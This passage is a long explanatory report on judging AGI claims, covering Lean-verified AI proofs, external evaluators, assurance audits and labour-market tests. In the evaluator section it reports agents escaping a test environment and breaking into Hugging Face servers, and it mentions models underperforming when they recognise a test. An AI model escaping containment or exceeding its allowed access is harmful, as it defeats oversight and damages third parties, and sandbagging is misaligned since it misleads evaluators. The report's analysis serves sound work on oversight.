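Unlike some kinds of work, mathematics can be graded reliably, even when the person announcing a result stands to profit from it. Anyone can confirm that 1,000,001 equals 101 × 9,901 by multiplying the numbers. A proof is much longer, but people can still check it without using the model that wrote it. The check does not show who or what found the proof, which matters a great deal for claims about AGI.

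In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Many of the proofs were in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. No one is going to read all 13 million lines, so anyone checking the proof needs to know which parts a person has to read.

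The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Together with the official guide, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they amount to the following procedure:

1. A person reads the formal statement of the theorem and confirms that it says what mathematicians mean by it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement all the same, though nobody could then prove it.
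2. Someone compiles the code, preferably on an isolated system, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.
3. A program called comparator takes a trusted file that contains the statement but no proof, and confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. This catches code that changes the notation so that an easier theorem looks like the hard one.
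4. Lean's kernel, a small program on which everything else relies, checks the logic. The user also lists the proof's axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and any others mean that the proof has a gap, assumes something extra or trusts a calculation that the kernel did not check. For a proof they have reason to distrust, users also run several independently written kernels.

Kernels can have bugs, and in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited one in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers say they released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). That summer Breitner began work on a kernel that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without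 being asked.

The first step, which a computer cannot do, is to check that the Lean code states the result the paper claims. This step is easy to skip. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that this theorem was the conjecture itself.

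Even an expert may find the statement hard to check. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most exotic definitions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from a sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

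Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers *s* for which the sum that defines it has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that at every other zero, the real part of *s* is exactly ½. His proposal, if true, limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its predicted value.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

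Outsiders needed about a day to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched the theorem to the official statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof.

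How much of the work Claude did is harder to establish. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had Claude start with an easier version of the problem, then moved the search to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that the result seems to have needed his expertise. The proof is therefore evidence of what a strong number theorist and Claude can do together. Because the work took months, it may also have involved more than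 one version of Claude.

Experts could not follow the outline Alpöge published with the code. One told Quanta that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, so mathematicians should not count this as one. That may be a fair complaint about what mathematics has gained so far, but it matters less for judging ability, because Alpöge and Claude still had to find a valid argument, which no one else had done in 167 years.

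Solving the Riemann hypothesis is also stronger evidence than solving an open problem that a company may have chosen because it suited its model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Few people expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

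### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Models seem to have needed much less help with a famous problem in computer science. In 3-SAT, the task is to set *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs exponentially many steps in the worst case, with the number growing at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed *c* above zero.

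OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in work released on October 26, 2026, with a computer-checked Lean proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, published that month, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These let people understand the result as well as confirm it. Experts had also explained an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

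Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Lean can confirm that such an algorithm works, but the only evidence that the model had no human input is Anthropic's statement. OpenAI signed its October 26 results with only the company's name. A spokesperson told Quanta that an earlier paper was the work of "everyone at OpenAI", which does not separate the model's contribution from the staff's. Still, two rival companies reported that their systems had refuted the same hypothesis, and it is less likely that both exaggerated the AI's role than that one did.

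### Navier–Stokes and the model that OpenAI was selling

Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the great open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

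An internal OpenAI model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" found the argument on September 5, after about 88 hours. Astra, which OpenAI had just launched, then translated the argument into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours. That work is valuable and difficult, but it shows skill at formalising an argument rather than discovering one. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether Astra was AGI, and much more about the abilities of an internal model that outsiders could not test. OpenAI's account is the only evidence for this division of labour, though the company had no obvious reason to play down its new product.

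OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, some looking for a proof and others for a disproof. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved other agents from the remaining Millennium Prize problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also collected useful ideas from the groups and passed them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

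Some of the inspiration may also have come from outside the company. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that it later connected to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that the company took on the proof after learning that the two were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If the main idea came from people, the proof would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence of the model's ability.

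OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof was the first solution of the official problem, but according to Williams, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on November 20, the day of the Riemann proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that the published version was narrower than the announcement had suggested. It covers flows with an outside force, which is enough to settle the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. The institute would in any case require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to thedreamers.us.

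Ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1 are better evidence about Astra itself. OpenAI credited Astra with solving ten open problems and supplied Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Outsiders still have to confirm that such results are new, because Lean does not check whether somebody has already solved the problem. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that were already published.

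### Protein designs

Most scientific results are harder to check, because somebody has to do an experiment. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

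An outsider who has the sequences can repeat such a test without access to the model, but needs a laboratory rather than a large computer. The result is also less clear-cut, because whether a protein counts as binding depends on how strongly it must attach and how sensitive the measurement is. A protein that binds its target is not necessarily a useful drug. Specialised biology models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so GPT-6.2 did not produce the result alone.

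An 11% success rate can still be useful, because a laboratory can test many designs and keep the ones that work. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time (1 − 0.89²⁰). Judging the model's skill would also require knowing how often specialised tools succeed on the same targets. The figure has one advantage over a published proof because it counts the failures.

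### Failed attempts, cost and breadth

Ten correct proofs could come from 20 attempts with a 50% success rate, or from 10,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate, and Lean would accept them in both cases. A few developers and researchers have disclosed some of their failures. Mathematicians who tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025 improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. OpenAI disclosed that it had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, and it announced a solution to only one.

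The successful Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. At an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, that would cost $3.9 million, nearly four times the prize. This is cheap for a historic result but far too expensive for ordinary office work. A proof also doesn't show how reliable a single agent is, because thousands can fail as long as one succeeds and a computer can recognise the success.

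The proofs show that some AI systems, including ones the public cannot use, have very high ability in mathematics, though they had varying amounts of human help. The Charter's definition of AGI requires far more breadth. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on every task Epoch AI gave it, and Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI, but much paid work cannot be tested that way.

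## Outside evaluators with access to the model

Published results can show that an AI system did something remarkable, but not how much help it had, how often it failed or what else it can do. To find out, someone outside the company has to use the model and, ideally, see the company's records. Several organisations now do this, mostly to judge how dangerous a model is rather than how general. Their conclusions depend on what the company lets them see.

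### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | What customers get today | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Early access before release | Whether the company's launch claims hold up | Whether the company will change the model before releasing it |
| Model without safeguards | Abilities that refusals and filters normally hide | What the public version would let a user do |
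| Internal models | Whether the company has something stronger than it sells | How the company trained it, and on what |
| Training records and staff interviews | Whether the model had seen the test tasks, how much people helped, which results the company left out | Anything the company deliberately conceals |

The public versions of Astra have filters that block its most advanced cybersecurity work, so tests of those versions measure the filters as well as the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switches off the filters in some of its tests "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI put it.

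Access to internal models would have helped evaluators assess the Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI credited to a model "significantly more capable" than Astra. They could have tested that model on office work as well. By reading the logs and speaking to staff, evaluators could also check Anthropic's statement that Claude found its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input.

### Who the evaluators are

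AISI, a research organisation within the British government, was founded in 2023 and says it has studied more than 30 advanced systems. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, also reviews companies' assessments of the risks their models pose. Apollo Research focuses on whether models scheme against the people in charge of them. Private firms also do some of this work, including Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability, and the consultancy Accenture, which has set up an evaluation practice with Anthropic.

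British taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not need a developer's money, but it still depends on the developer's cooperation because only the developer can supply an unreleased model or turn off a released model's safeguards.

### A claim that an outsider confirmed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

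In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. The rating made Astra sound powerful, but unlike the announcement of the AGI era, it also required OpenAI to add safeguards before releasing the model.

AISI published its own test on December 1. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weak point for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber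 test in five hours* that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also tested a pre-release version of that model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the safeguards were off for every model, so the results do not describe what the public versions will do.

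Even so, this is much better evidence than a company's own claim. OpenAI did not write the test, its previous model failed it, and AISI's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The result is also unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is therefore probably above 78%.

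The 12 runs all took place on the same network, so they are weaker evidence about other networks. They are mainly relevant to the second way of reaching the Critical level, since the first requires success against many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a separate test. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

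AISI could confirm OpenAI's rating because the rating refers to a written threshold for one kind of ability. To show that a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator may need to see it do so only once. Showing that a model can do *most* economically valuable work requires evidence from a great many kinds of work, and breaking into a network is almost no evidence of whether a model could run a payroll or train a new colleague. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy but never met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

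### When a model fails a test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because of poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator did not get the best out of it. The evaluator may have used the wrong instructions, too little computing power or unsuitable tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a short audit through a company's programming interface cannot detect abilities that require sophisticated elicitation. A model may also perform below its ability, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested.

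Poor elicitation makes failing ARC-AGI-3 weaker evidence against AGI. In the earlier example, 95% of systems with AGI and 40% of other systems passed, so failing cut the chance of AGI from 20% to 2%. Suppose poor settings lower those pass rates to 60% and 20%. Systems with AGI are then half as likely to fail as other systems (a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5), and failing cuts the chance of AGI only to 11%.

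Evaluators can deal with this by wording a negative result narrowly. For a three-week audit, Brundage and colleagues suggest "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Such a result depends on the search as much as on the model, so it deserves more weight if the search was long and the evaluators were skilled.

### Who sets the terms

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that current evaluations are not independent enough. Most outside evaluations happen because a company agrees to them or pays for them, and the company controls the terms either way. Developers have limited what evaluators can learn about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. Evaluators may also face restrictions on what they can publish.

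The paper compares paid evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk. An AI company that chooses its own evaluator could create similar pressure without asking for anything improper, because the evaluator would want to be hired again.

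Another problem besides money is that many evaluators know the companies' employees socially and share their ideas about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. American drug companies already pay fees toward the government's review of their clinical trials. Evaluators would record their plans before testing and could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain less by withholding information.

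The rating-agency comparison shows that evaluators have a bad incentive, but not that they have acted on it. ARC Prize, which takes donations from AI companies, still published Astra's lower score. However, an AI company claiming AGI could shop around more easily than a bank could. The bank had to find an agency with a lenient view of its securities, whereas the AI company could choose an evaluator with an easier definition of AGI, and both the company and the evaluator could be completely honest about the results.

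### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after a series of incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. In the best-known incident, disclosed in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company is using only internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had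 an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. It also applies to AGI claims, because a company would probably have the first AGI system for some time before anyone else could use it.

Kalkar and colleagues are more suspicious of embedding evaluators in a company. They fear that evaluators working on terms the company has agreed to will end up answering its questions instead of the public's. Evaluators may need to work inside the company to see enough, but that does not justify letting the company choose them or edit their reports.

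On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Its criteria for independence require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

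Anthropic soon used that right. In early November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had warned investors about the same subject that week. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

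METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, although they cannot check the reasoning. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

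OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with four assessors on November 16 for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and the planned investigations but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged on September 12. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met that weaker promise and hoped the first phase would lead to employee-level access.

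### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the promise and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Contact with METR is part of the dispute. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said on October 9 that its investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he did it but was given no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni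 had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and its public statement, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The public statement did not specify what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who share secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator it invited in.

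The uncertainty is a problem for evaluators, whose interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. An employee who does not know why three colleagues were fired may say as little as possible. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### Audits with graded assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits to state how much confidence they justify. Miles Brundage, who made the ten-task bet with Gary Marcus, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

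| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit, any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, some training data, computing records, interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
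| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the best that current practice had achieved and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of the many contributors to the paper work for METR or Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

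The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most useful one for verifying an AGI claim. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests, confirm that the model they are examining is the one in use, and can detect whether the company published only its best results.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. California has created an official designation for evaluators but does not require developers to use one. Neither state's law requires anyone to determine whether a model is AGI.

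### What an audit of AGI would need

A safety auditor can compare a company's conduct with its own safety policy, the law and industry practice. An AGI auditor would first need a definition of AGI and a pass mark, both set before the test. OpenAI and Microsoft never told the public what criteria their expert panel would use.

Under the Charter's definition, the auditor would then need a fair sample of economically valuable work. If a system could do 60% of all tasks as well as a professional, an auditor who accepted a 5% risk of a false positive would need about 150 randomly chosen tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the share was above half. Paying people to do the same tasks for comparison might not be very expensive, since the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost clients, in total, less than half the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

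Drawing the sample would be harder, because no complete list of the world's paid tasks exists and many tasks are difficult to separate from the rest of the job. The auditor would also have to watch the system for months to see whether it learned from its mistakes, and record every time a person stepped in. A safety audit doesn't need most of this, because a model may be dangerous even if it retains nothing from one day to the next and occasionally needs help.

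Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version, setting and uses that the evaluator examined. It would not automatically extend to an updated model or to the whole model family. This rule makes sense for safety, where a small change can create a new danger. But AGI is a claim about breadth, including tasks that nobody has tried. An auditor following this rule could certify that one version of Astra had done 150 tasks as well as professionals, and readers would have to decide for themselves how far that result extended to other work.

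## Whether general AI would cause mass layoffs, and how soon

An audit of general ability would be slow and expensive, so many people rely on a cheaper test. If AGI had arrived, they say, employers would be laying people off in huge numbers. The argument has four steps:

1. AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. If it also costs less than employees, employers will use it instead of them.
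3. Employers who do this will need far fewer people and will lay off the rest.
4. So if no wave of layoffs comes, the claim that AGI has arrived is false.

The conclusion holds only if the earlier steps hold and someone specifies how long to wait for layoffs. Each step is disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, explains that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ because they rest on different assumptions about how fast AI will improve and spread, how well it can substitute for people, and how firms and workers will adapt.

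### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A program would pass if it could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs it could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, but he thought human-level AI meant being able to do so.

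Nils Nilsson later specified that his test was whether "we have the capability to automate" the jobs, whether or not anyone did so, and he did not propose counting layoffs. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, notes this clarification. One of his reasons was that many of the jobs would probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams.

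Nilsson also argued against building a special-purpose machine for each job, in a passage quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). He wanted one general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The layoff test drops both of his conditions, because it measures what employers do instead of what the machine can do, and it would give the same result for one general system as for a thousand narrow ones.

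### Nadella's growth test

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a different economic test in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Satya Nadella*). He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add some $10 trillion in a year.

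Nadella had a commercial reason to dismiss such announcements, since Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still contained the AGI clause. But his test is a good safeguard against exaggeration, because tuning a harness can't make the world economy grow by 10%. It would also detect AI that makes people much more productive without replacing them, which the layoff test misses.

But 10% annual growth would be very hard to reach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, note in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that growth averaged less than 3% a year during the Industrial Revolution. They expect the sectors where AI helps least to slow growth in the rest of the economy.

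AGI could exist and still fail the growth test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI takes over 60% of them at almost no cost, and everyone moves to the remaining 40%. Output can then rise to 2.5 times its old level (1 ÷ 0.4). That is growth of 9.6% a year if the change takes ten years, but only 3.1% if it takes 30. Ordinary growth is therefore only weak evidence against AGI, though growth of 10% a year would be strong evidence of an extraordinary technology.

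### Cost and scarce computing capacity

A system can do a job better than people and still cost more than they do. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, cost far more per game than the human testers earned.

Employers also have to pay for checking and for failures. For example, a task that takes an employee four hours at $50 an hour costs $200. If an AI attempt costs $20 and an employee spends an hour checking it, each attempt costs $70. If half the attempts fail and the employee then has to do the task from scratch, the average cost is $170 ($70 plus half of $200). Few companies would reorganise a department to save 15%. If only one attempt in ten fails, the average cost drops to $90, and the 55% saving is a much stronger reason to reorganise.

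Prices also depend on how many employers want the same chips. If most tried to hand their office work to AI in the same year, computing capacity would run short and its price would rise until some gave up. Nadella agreed with Patel's suggestion that computing would be the main bottleneck to AI-driven growth. But he also expected companies to build too many data centres and push prices down, so the shortage may only delay the replacement of office workers.

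### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most jobs combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Somebody decides what to make, somebody makes it, and somebody checks the result and takes responsibility. So far AI has mainly shortened the execution step.

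Studies have found that software developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instantaneous and everything else took as long as before, a developer would get between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much done. Another study followed 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%.

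These figures are good evidence that writing code was never the main constraint. They are weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that better AI will not overcome the constraints that remain. One reason they give for having people check the code is that today's AI is too unreliable to ship unchecked, a problem that better AI could fix. A system that outperformed people at most valuable work would presumably be good at checking software and deciding what to build. Accountability could remain a constraint, because a client may want a person or company to sue, however good the software is.

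The blogger theahura (2026) goes further in *AI is not a normal technology*. He has heard no convincing argument that any particular human task, including managing other AIs, will always be beyond AI. If AI can do everything better than people, he thinks that almost by definition no jobs will be left.

### Rising demand and comparative advantage

Economists have two reasons to doubt that general AI would cause mass layoffs. One is that automation changes how much people buy. *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) summarises the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish three effects of automation. Machines take over some tasks (displacement), higher productivity raises the demand for people in the tasks that remain, and new technology creates tasks that did not exist before, as power looms created work for the technicians who maintained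 them.

The economist David Autor uses the example of cash machines. Their number in the United States grew from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to figures quoted by Slate Star Codex. However, tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

Whether employment rises or falls depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI cuts the labour in each piece of software by 40%, software companies will need fewer people unless customers buy at least 67% more software (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is far from its limit. Demand for food, by contrast, is limited by how much people can eat, and the share of American workers employed on farms fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000.

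The other reason is comparative advantage, a principle from the 19th-century economist David Ricardo that Foresight Institute applies to machines. Even if AI is better than people at everything, a company can gain by giving people the work where they are least far behind. For example, an AI might be able to write 20 reports or answer 40 phone calls in an hour of computing time, while a person can write one report or answer eight calls in an hour. If the AI answers 40 calls, the company gives up 20 reports, but if five people answer them, it gives up only the five reports they could have written, so it ends up with 15 more.

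Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. In this example, five people working for an hour do as much as one hour of computing. If that hour of computing costs $10, no employer will pay each person more than $2 an hour. If a shortage of chips pushes the price to $200, they could each earn up to $40 an hour. Foresight quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says technologists generally expect that machines will eventually do almost all jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

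The Charter's definition is far less extreme, because it covers only "most" work, which leaves a good deal for people to do. But the remaining jobs may pay less. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of people's expertise as well as eliminate some jobs. Layoff counts will not include someone who keeps a job at two-thirds of the old salary.

### Employers can stop hiring first

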